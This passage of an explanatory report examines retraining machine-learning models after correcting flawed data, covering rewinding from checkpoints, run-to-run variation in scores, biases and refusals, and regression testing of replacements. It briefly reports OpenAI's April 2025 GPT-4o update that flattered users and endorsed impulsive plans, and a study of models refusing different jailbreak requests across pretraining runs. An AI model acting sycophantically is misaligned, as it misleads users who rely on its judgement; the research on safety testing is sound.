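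Take nine records, A to I, in batches of three. The owner deletes B:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old run | A, B, C | D, E, F | G, H, I |
| B deleted, gap closed | A, C, D | E, F, G | H, I |
| B deleted, slot left empty | A, –, C | D, E, F | G, H, I |

Leaving B's slot empty changes only the first batch, whereas moving later records up to fill it changes all three. The owner should also still divide the first batch's total loss by three, so that A and C count exactly as much as before. Shuffling makes the problem worse, because the same seed generally puts 59,999 records in quite a different order from 60,000. The owner can avoid this by shuffling the original list and then skipping the deleted records.

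Language models have the same problem with text. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues joined the documents into one long stream with a separator after each, then cut it into pieces of 4,097 tokens. Deleting a 1,000-token document and its separator would move every later cut by 1,001 tokens relative to the text. To avoid this, the owner could replace the document with filler of the same length, leave the filler out of the loss, and prevent the model from using it as context.

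The postal service can repeat its old run more closely because it is changing labels rather than deleting images. Every batch can contain the same images in the same order as before. But the first batch with a corrected label gives the parameters different values, and every later step starts from those values.

To calculate the size of this first difference, suppose the classifier adds an adjustable constant to each label's score. Correcting one label from four to seven changes the slope of that image's loss by 1 for each of those two labels' constants. With a step size of 0.1 and 128 images per batch, each of these constants differs between the two runs by 0.1/128, or about 0.0008, after one step. This is more than a million times the single-bit change that made networks disagree on a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

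Exact repetition is still useful for checking the new run. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses to compare training runs bit by bit and find the first point at which they differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty faults in production. The postal service could make the same comparison. Its old and new runs should match exactly until the first batch with a corrected label, so an earlier mismatch would mean that something else had changed.

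### Resuming from a checkpoint

An owner can avoid repeating the early part of the run by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the first bad example. Training up to that point is the same with the old data and the corrected data, so the resumed run can match exactly what retraining from the start on the corrected data would have produced. This requires the same batches and exactly reproducible arithmetic. Besides the saved parameters, the owner needs the training method's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, including any partly used piece of text.

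How much this saves depends on where the bad data were. If 99 bad documents are scattered at random through data that the run reads once, the first appears on average 1% of the way through, and the owner must repeat almost everything. If they all came from a source added for the last tenth of training, the owner can keep the first nine tenths of the run. The postal service would save practically nothing, because a bad label almost certainly appeared in its classifier's first ten batches.

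Resuming from a later checkpoint leaves some influence of the bad data. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, proved that such rewinding can still approximate retraining, but only for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the proof to SGD. Suppose the full run has T steps, and the owner removes m of the n examples, goes back K steps and trains for K steps on the rest. When training keeps the parameters within fixed limits, the expected distance between the rewound and fully retrained parameters is at most:

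(2Gm / nβ) × [(1 + αβ)^T − (1 + αβ)^K]

Here α is the step size and β limits how abruptly the slope of an example's loss can change, as in the analysis by Hardt and colleagues. G is the steepest that slope can be for any example. Before the checkpoint, the bad examples make the old run diverge from the run that never used them. After it, both runs use the same data, but the existing gap between them can keep compounding.

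With a convex loss and a suitable step size, the limit is 2αGm(T − K)/n, which is proportional to the number of steps not repeated. The table compares the two for a run of 1,000 steps with αβ = 0.01.

| Share of the run repeated | Limit on the distance, convex loss | Limit on the distance, non-convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
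| All | 0% | 0% |

These are worst cases, so rewinding halfway may work much better than the table suggests. But when the loss is not convex, the theory guarantees little unless the owner repeats nearly the whole run.

The formal guarantee also requires random noise, which hides the remaining difference. The noise ensures that any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely for one model as for the other, plus a small allowance. With ε = 1 and an allowance of 0.02, the standard deviation of the noise in every parameter must be about 311 times the limit on the distance between the models. That much noise would ruin a network unless the limit is tiny.

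The proof also assumes conditions that ordinary training often fails to meet. The slope of the loss must change smoothly, but in networks with ReLU neurons it jumps when a neuron switches on. Training must use plain SGD and draw each batch at random from the full dataset, whereas most training goes through a shuffled list. A second version of the theorem drops the fixed limits on the parameters but assumes limits on the starting loss and on how much the slopes vary.

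In experiments without noise, Mu and Klabjan compared rewinding with continuing training from the final parameters. On hospital records, rewinding moved the network towards the retrained one, while continuing moved it away from both the old and the retrained networks. On photographs of faces, continuing barely changed the network, while rewinding lowered accuracy on the removed images, as intended, but brought the parameters no closer to the retrained ones.

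If nobody saved a checkpoint, the owner may be able to reconstruct one by working backwards through the training steps. In the 2024 experiments, this worked fairly well for up to half of the run, but then errors built up. The method applies to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, so it would not recover checkpoints from an ordinary SGD run.

An owner who resumes from a checkpoint should also reuse the old data order. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the choices had differed from the start. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity fades quickly, but they disturbed the parameters only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving different random choices until the end.

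### Runs that stayed close

The best evidence that retraining can end near the old model comes from Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They trained image classifiers with and without certain images, either 100 from one class or the whole class. The loss on the remaining images was almost flat along the straight line between the original and retrained parameters. They also trained a network twice with the same seed, once with the class labelled 5 and once without it. The image filters that responded specifically to that class differed, while others were identical.

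These runs had much in common. Golatkar and colleagues first trained each network on a related dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 tests, and started both versions from the resulting parameters. They then fine-tuned with a small, constant step size and did not randomly alter the images. To retrain, they replaced the removed samples in the existing data loader. They state that they used the same seed for both models when estimating how much information remained about the removed images, but they do not say this specifically about the straight-line test.

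The result is therefore good evidence about repeating a late stage of training but weak evidence about retraining from scratch. Golatkar and colleagues credit the shared pretraining with keeping the runs together and describe the case without it as an open challenge. The networks may still give different answers for individual images, as any two networks in the same basin may.

The small step size may have mattered too. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its random starting parameters by different amounts. With SGD and a small step size, every version learned the training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting parameters to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes left this gap essentially unchanged.

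Other training methods largely eliminated the gap. It was between 4 and 5 percentage points with Adam and two related methods. It disappeared with a well-tuned version of SGD that used larger steps, a penalty on large parameters and random image alterations, and accuracy was then 94.2%.

Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting parameters and averaged their results over ten seeds, so they did not test whether different seeds lead to the same network. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that they do not, because their networks disagreed on a tenth of images even though training also used larger steps and a penalty on large parameters. A training method can therefore remove the effect of the starting scale on accuracy while individual answers still vary by chance. Reusing the old starting parameters is probably most valuable when the new run uses small steps, as in Golatkar and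 colleagues' experiments.

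## Which behaviours stay the same across training runs

Retraining rarely reproduces the old parameters, but it restores much of the old behaviour. Researchers measure how much by training several models on the same data and comparing them. Overall test scores hardly change from run to run, but behaviour on unusual inputs can change completely. Refusals, on which a language model's safety partly depends, vary more than test scores but less than behaviour on unusual inputs.

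### Average scores

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting parameters. They scored every model on 13 standard tests at 21 points during training. The table gives the results for five of the tests. The spread is the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over training.

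| Test | Number of questions | Average final score | Spread between runs, in points | 95% margin of error for one model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.99 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 3.98 |
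| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 8.30 |

The margin of error, which reflects chance in which questions a test contains, was larger than the spread between runs on all 13 tests. The spread was widest on the shortest tests. On COPA it was 2.15 points, or about two questions. A steady score can also mean that the models have learned nothing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, all ten models scored near the 25% expected from guessing.

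Other experiments with fewer runs gave similar results. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from three seeds, changing both the starting parameters and the data order. The three models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds was about half a point for models with 1.34 billion parameters and less than 0.1 for models with 3.33 billion, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

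Averages are this stable partly because gains and losses cancel. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions, and on 1,000 of them only one model is right, with each model equally likely to be that one. Their totals will typically differ by about √1,000, or 32 questions, which is only 0.3 percentage points.

Training runs can differ more on individual parts of a test than on the overall score. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether their models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The three runs' overall grammar scores differed by at most 1.6 points. On agreement within phrases such as "these books", the runs scored 96.0%, 95.3% and 96.2%. On words such as "ever", which are normally acceptable only in certain contexts, they scored 58.5%, 66.1% and 66.5%. Some grammar scores also change a lot during a single run, so part of this eight-point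 difference may be temporary.

Variation in average scores between runs can also come from either the models or the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test sentences was 0.21, so most of the apparent variation came from the limited number of test sentences. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

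The benefit of changing a training recipe can also vary between runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in their three runs. But *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested similar warm-ups on smaller models, some with 154 million parameters, and with most setups the same warm-up made training more efficient in some runs and less efficient in others. The benefit of correcting the training data could be equally unreliable.

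### Word predictions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can compare two models in more detail than test scores allow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If model A gives each possible token s the probability p(s) and model B gives it q(s), the divergence is:

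KL = sum over all s of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

Suppose only two words are possible, and model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while model B gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. If the models agree exactly, it is zero. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of English text and over pairs of models from five seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

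The models did not simply grow more alike as they trained. They went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Barely changes | Almost nothing; every word is still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the preceding words |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | How to make better use of text much earlier in the passage |

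The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while they grew less alike. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest did not, and they finished training about as different from one another as they had started.

This makes sense because two models that predicted text perfectly would have to give the same probabilities, so runs must eventually converge as they improve. How soon they converge depends on the word. Predictions of common words, and of function words such as "the" and "of", became similar across runs, while predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. For rare words, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, because at the start every model gave nearly equal probabilities to all words.

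A replacement language model is therefore more likely to reproduce the original's grammar and common phrasing than its handling of specialist terms or unusual names. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only a small sample of English text, but found similar late phases in BERT models and on a grammar test.

### Social and cognitive biases

A model's biases can vary widely between runs even when its accuracy does not. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting parameters and data orders. They trained a small classifier on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested each classifier on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points.

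To measure gender bias, Sellam and colleagues calculated how strongly each model's handling of "he" and "she" correlated with the proportions of men and women in US occupations. A correlation of zero would mean no link. Across the 25 pretraining runs, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Training the small classifier also involves chance, so they trained it five times per BERT model and averaged the results. The standard deviation across the averages was 0.11, about twice the 0.05 they would have expected if the pretraining run made no difference.

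The same researchers then tested a data correction, in one of the few experiments that closely resemble replacing a flawed model. They randomly swapped "he" and "she" in the pretraining text to weaken the link between gender and occupation. They continued training each of the 25 models on the altered text and, separately, trained 25 new models on it from scratch.

| Models | Accuracy | Average correlation with occupational statistics |
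|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.6% | 0.42 |
| Original models, with further training on altered text | 62.3% | 0.26 |
| New models, trained from scratch on altered text | 62.2% | 0.19 |

Both corrections reduced the bias on average without appreciably changing accuracy. Retraining from scratch did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Chance can hide this effect when only one old model is compared with one new one. If bias varies as much across the corrected runs as across the original ones, and roughly follows a bell curve, about one new model in fourteen would be at least as biased as the model it replaced. Its owner might conclude that the correction had failed, although it works on average. If the old model happened to be unusually biased, its owner might instead credit the correction with an improvement that was mostly luck.

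When only post-training changes, the old model's biases are more likely to remain. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to matching questions with and without the misleading element.

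In one study, researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its usual instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. The models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. On a clustering score where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal, but versions of two other base models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, gave the same ordering. Bias scores also varied between fine-tuning seeds, slightly more than MMLU scores did, and some individual biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

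Itzhak and colleagues did not repeat pretraining, and OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a base model's biases come from its data or from chance in pretraining. Results from Sellam and colleagues suggest that chance can account for a substantial part of these biases, at least for gender bias in BERT.

### Inputs unlike the training data

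Runs differ most on inputs unlike those in the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final classifier. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

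McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This fails when the words change roles. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will answer that it does. The 100 models' accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

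The models varied in how much they had learned to use word order, from hardly at all to some extent, but the ordinary test could not distinguish them. Nearly all the models did well on nearly every type of sentence where the shortcut happened to give the right answer.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the more successful models and those using the shortcut lie in separate basins. Models that share a base model can therefore end up in different basins.

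Repeating pretraining adds further variation, and again most of it appears on unfamiliar inputs. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their 25 BERT models several times each and counted how often two of the resulting models agreed:

| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6% | 90.1% |
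| The same task, with sentences where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

### Behaviour that the data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. If the procedure checks only that performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, where changing only the random seed altered how models behaved on more demanding tests.

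Training runs tend to agree on behaviour that the training data strongly constrains, and can differ on the rest. The two XOR networks described earlier are a small example, since they give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on inputs between those examples. In a real dataset, millions of sentences contain "the", and a model that predicts it badly has a higher loss, so every successful run learns to predict it well. A rare name may appear only a few times, so runs may differ in how well they learn it. Similarly, if word order seldom changes the right answer in the training data, a model that ignores it has nearly the same loss as one that uses it, so which of the two a run produces can depend on chance.

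D'Amour and colleagues distinguish faults caused by underspecification from faults that a model learns from patterns in its data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they thought suspicious. Using the ink improved the network's score on the available images, so another training run would probably learn to use it too. A fault caused by underspecification should appear in some runs and not in others.

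Owners can investigate a fault by retraining the model a few times and checking how often the fault recurs. If the postal service trains its classifier five times on the old labels and every version misreads crossed sevens as fours, the data are the likely cause. If only two versions misread a seven with a smudged top, the data probably don't determine how to read it. Retraining might make that fault disappear, but it could return the next time the classifier is retrained. Adding clearly labelled smudged sevens is a better correction.

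Behaviour that stays the same across training runs can still be wrong. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, all 100 models answered 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples correctly, and all 100 answered 526 incorrectly. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some of those 526 examples have wrong labels. Others required arithmetic or knowledge of the world, such as roughly how long a forearm is. Even on this ordinary test, the results for eight examples were almost pure chance, with exactly half of the models right.

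Owners who want to keep a behaviour that the training data don't determine can add examples of it. Suppose the postal service's staff sort torn envelopes by hand because the old classifier reads these envelopes with low confidence. If the training images include no torn envelopes, the new classifier may misread them with high confidence, so the postal service should add some with a label such as "unreadable".

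### Refusals

Chang, Kuo and colleagues were the first to test whether a language model's refusals survive a repeat of its pretraining, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They started from 75 base models with about a billion parameters each, made from 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

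Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and a separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's refusal rate for every request, and the correlation between these rates for each pair of models. The correlation is high if two models tend to refuse the same requests, even if one refuses more often overall.

With only 20 responses per request, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers therefore estimated each model's reliability, ρ, by comparing its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and adjusted the raw correlation r between models A and B:

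corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

If both reliabilities were 0.93, for example, a raw correlation of 0.75 would become 0.81. These are the corrected results:

| What the two models share | All 25 datasets | Main dataset only |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, in separate runs | Not tested | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
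| Neither the pretraining run nor the data | 0.779 | Not applicable |

Two models built on the same pretraining run refused almost the same requests. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation between the models' refusals by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets.

Reusing the seed helped very little. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, on their own hardware. The correlation was 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared run. They found no detectable effect from sharing only the starting parameters or only the data order. Summers and Dinneen similarly found that changing a single bit can make image classifiers disagree as much as changing the seed does. Using the actual parameters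 from one pretraining run did keep refusals the same.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and most of the pattern returns. Some of the agreement exists because some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard. For 1,212 of the requests, Chang and colleagues could subtract the general difficulty of the subject and the wording. The difference between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only its data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining pattern is distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Given one model's refusal rates, the researchers picked out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 requests. They identified the dataset behind a new pretraining run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

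The pretraining dataset matters much more for how often a model refuses than for which requests it refuses. Two models can both refuse 70% of requests without refusing the same ones. Chang and colleagues estimate that the dataset accounts for 49% of the variation in overall refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The ranges are wide (12% to 70% for the dataset), but the contrast with the correlations is clear. Changing the pretraining data can shift a model's overall refusal rate, but the owner learns little from this about which refusals will change.

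Even the overall rate is hard to judge from one model. A single model's rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for its dataset, so two models trained on the same data would typically differ by about five points. When the researchers ranked two datasets by testing one model from each, 23.4% of the time the order was the opposite of the one they got from the full set of models. If a developer corrects the pretraining data, retrains once and measures a refusal rate three points higher, the increase could therefore come from variation between training runs rather than the correction.

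Several checks support the main result. The effect also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when the researchers replaced the safety examples used in the first stage of post-training with examples from other sources. To check that the labelling model had not caused the effect, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand without knowing which model had written them. Models from the same pretraining run were again more alike than models from different runs, although the difference was somewhat smaller.

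The labelling model missed many refusals. It counted 52.8% of all responses as non-refusals, but an audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The correlations between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates. All the models belong to one family and had similar post-training, so models with other designs could behave differently.

Chang and colleagues do not establish why the pretraining run matters so much even though the models learn to refuse afterwards. A plausible explanation is that post-training includes only a limited number of refusals, which the model has to extend to new requests. How it extends them would depend on which requests the base model treats as similar, and the pretraining data may leave much of that undetermined.

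If the bad data entered only in post-training, the figure of 0.984 is a good reason to keep the base model. That figure is probably the best case, because the two post-training runs used identical examples, whereas a correction would change some of them. A developer who must repeat pretraining should expect the new model to comply with some requests that the old one reliably refused, even if post-training is unchanged. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own safety testing.

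### Larger models

The models in public rerun experiments are small compared with the leading models of 2026. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained are among the largest that researchers have pretrained repeatedly to compare runs. According to Chang and colleagues, each took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pretraining now often uses tens of trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred times as many. The largest models in the refusal experiments have about a billion parameters.

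Evidence on whether larger models vary less between training runs is mixed. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, separate runs of larger models became similar again faster, and more training data should determine more of a model's behaviour. But the larger BERT was less consistent than the smaller one when fine-tuned, and refusals show no clear trend with size. On the main dataset, the correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion. Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which many developers add at the end of post-training and which could make runs more or less alike.

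Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat pretraining just to measure this variation. Repeating only post-training costs much less, but in the refusal experiments it would have missed most of the differences in which requests the models refused.

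## Comparing the new model with the old one

To decide whether to put a replacement into service, its owner should compare it with the old model on individual cases, since average scores show so little. The comparison should start before the old model is taken out of service, because afterwards it may be impossible to find out how that model would have handled a case.

### Recording what the old model does

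Users can rely heavily on behaviour that no test covers, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in its chatbot ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, the previous default, from most users. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, published the next day, Willison (2025) called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest single complaint about the launch. OpenAI restored it for paying users within a week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

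GPT-5 was a new model, not a rerun of GPT-4o's training on corrected data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes it as a system of two language models and a router that picks one for each request. The case shows what people miss when a familiar model disappears, but it provides no evidence about how a model varies when its training is rerun.

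*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work, including routines built around its style of output, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts and used a protest hashtag, so they show what some people relied on but can't be used to estimate how common that reliance was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that users also discussed notice periods, migration and whether OpenAI should keep old versions available.

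OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT because some users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. When it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, though this may understate demand because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

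Users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but such complaints are hard to judge without measuring both the old and new models. In March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reported that no published study had yet measured the changes users described. Its own measurements did not support the claim that the newer models had lost empathy.

An earlier update to GPT-4o is closer to the case of an owner who repeats only post-training. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version with new post-training. This version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test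 for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started returning users to the previous version.

The best record of an old model is the model itself, since the owner can use it to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to keep the parameters of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. An owner should also keep the software and, for a language model, its standing instructions and the settings that control how random its replies are. If a regulator has ordered the owner to delete the old model, saved answers may be all the owner can keep, and the order may restrict those too.

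*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing models on a fixed "regression set", which can be an ordinary test set or a collection of critical cases. The postal service needs both, so its set might contain 10,000 ordinary digits, several hundred each of faint, smudged and slanted ones, and some torn envelopes. The service should save the old classifier's confidence as well as its answers, because the hand-sorting of torn envelopes depends on that confidence. The owner of a language model should save several replies to each request, since two replies from the same model can differ by chance.

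To find changes that no test covers, the owner can run both models on the same inputs, without having to guess in advance what might have changed. The postal service could give a week's mail to both classifiers, act only on the old one's answers, and inspect the digits on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 200,000 digits, staff have 2,000 to check. The comparison will still miss any change that doesn't show up in that week's mail.

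### Counting negative flips

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The new model fixes 50 of the old model's errors and breaks 40 of its correct answers, so there are 40 negative flips:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Two rates are called the "negative flip rate". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the flips by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The second rate is the chance that a previously correct answer is now wrong, which is what matters to someone who relied on those answers.

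The two rates are close when the old model is accurate and far apart when it isn't. Sheng and Lu tested two versions of a model from the company Mistral on 5,000 mathematics problems. The old version solved 449, and the new one got 248 of those wrong. That is 55% of the old version's correct answers but only about 5% of all the problems. A report can avoid this confusion by giving all four counts, as in the table above.

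Yan and colleagues also give a relative rate for comparing tests of different difficulty. If the two models in the example made their errors independently, the new one would be wrong on 9% of the 900 cases the old one got right, or 81. It is actually wrong on 40, so the relative rate is 40/81, or 49%.

The one-point gain in accuracy may be luck. There were 90 cases on which exactly one model was right, and the new model was right on 10 more of them than the old one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √90, or 9.5.

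Changes from one wrong answer to another can also matter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSCLE* that users may have learned to work around a model's usual mistakes. For example, postal workers who double-check every four because the old classifier read crossed sevens as fours would not catch a crossed seven that the new one reads as a two. Echterhoff and colleagues propose counting every case in which the new model is wrong and its answer differs from the old one's. If 15 of the 50 cases that both models got wrong now have a different wrong answer, adding the 40 cases that only the new model got wrong gives a rate of 55/1,000, or 5.5%.

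Text with no single right answer, such as a summary, has to be scored rather than marked right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a human-written summary. When they moved from Meta's language model Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score hardly changed (32.1 to 32.3), but 49% of the individual summaries scored lower. Counting every small drop as a flip exaggerates the damage, so they also report the average size of the drops.

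### Training control models

The 40 flips in the example could come from the correction or from rerun variation. To find out, the owner can train control models on the uncorrected data, with the new model's recipe but different seeds, and compare each with the old model. The controls should also use the same software and hardware as the new model, or the effect of an upgrade could be mistaken for an effect of the correction.

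The control figures below are invented, to continue the example:

| Model | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 31 | 30 | 90.1% |
| Control 2 | 39 | 37 | 90.2% |
| Control 3 | 33 | 39 | 89.4% |
| Control 4 | 38 | 32 | 90.6% |
| Control 5 | 34 | 37 | 89.7% |
| Average of controls | 35 | 35 | 90.0% |
| New model, corrected data | 50 | 40 | 91.0% |

The controls, which had no correction, broke 35 correct answers on average, and one broke 39. The new model broke 40, which is weak evidence that the correction did any harm. It also fixed 50 wrong answers, well above the highest control's 39, so the correction probably did some good.

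Controls can also help to explain a particular flip, but only if the owner trains several models on the corrected data too. Suppose all five controls get a case right and the single new model gets it wrong. This is weak evidence that the correction caused the flip, because a case that goes wrong in one run out of ten on either dataset has a 59% chance of being right in all five controls. If five models trained on the corrected data all get the case wrong, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of five right controls and five wrong corrected models is at most 1 in 1,024 for a case that the correction doesn't affect.

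Xie and colleagues provide a real comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned BERT on several tasks, then either repeated the fine-tuning with a different seed or switched to another pretrained model. The table gives negative flips as a share of all cases, averaged over five seeds:

| Change | Is the sentence grammatical? | Do two sentences mean the same? | Are two questions duplicates? | Does one sentence follow from another? |
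|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 3.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Larger BERT | 3.2% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| RoBERTa | 4.7% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| ALBERT | 10.7% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

On two of the four tasks, switching to RoBERTa, a model with improved pretraining, broke fewer answers than changing the seed did. Without the seed comparison, a reader might blame the new model for flips that a rerun with a new seed would also have caused. On every task, switching to ALBERT, which has a different design, broke more answers than changing the seed did. Answers can be far less stable on small tasks. On one with about 2,500 training examples, changing the seed alone broke 11.4% of all answers.

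### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on how much the result varies between runs and how small a difference the owner wants to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use the standard formula, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

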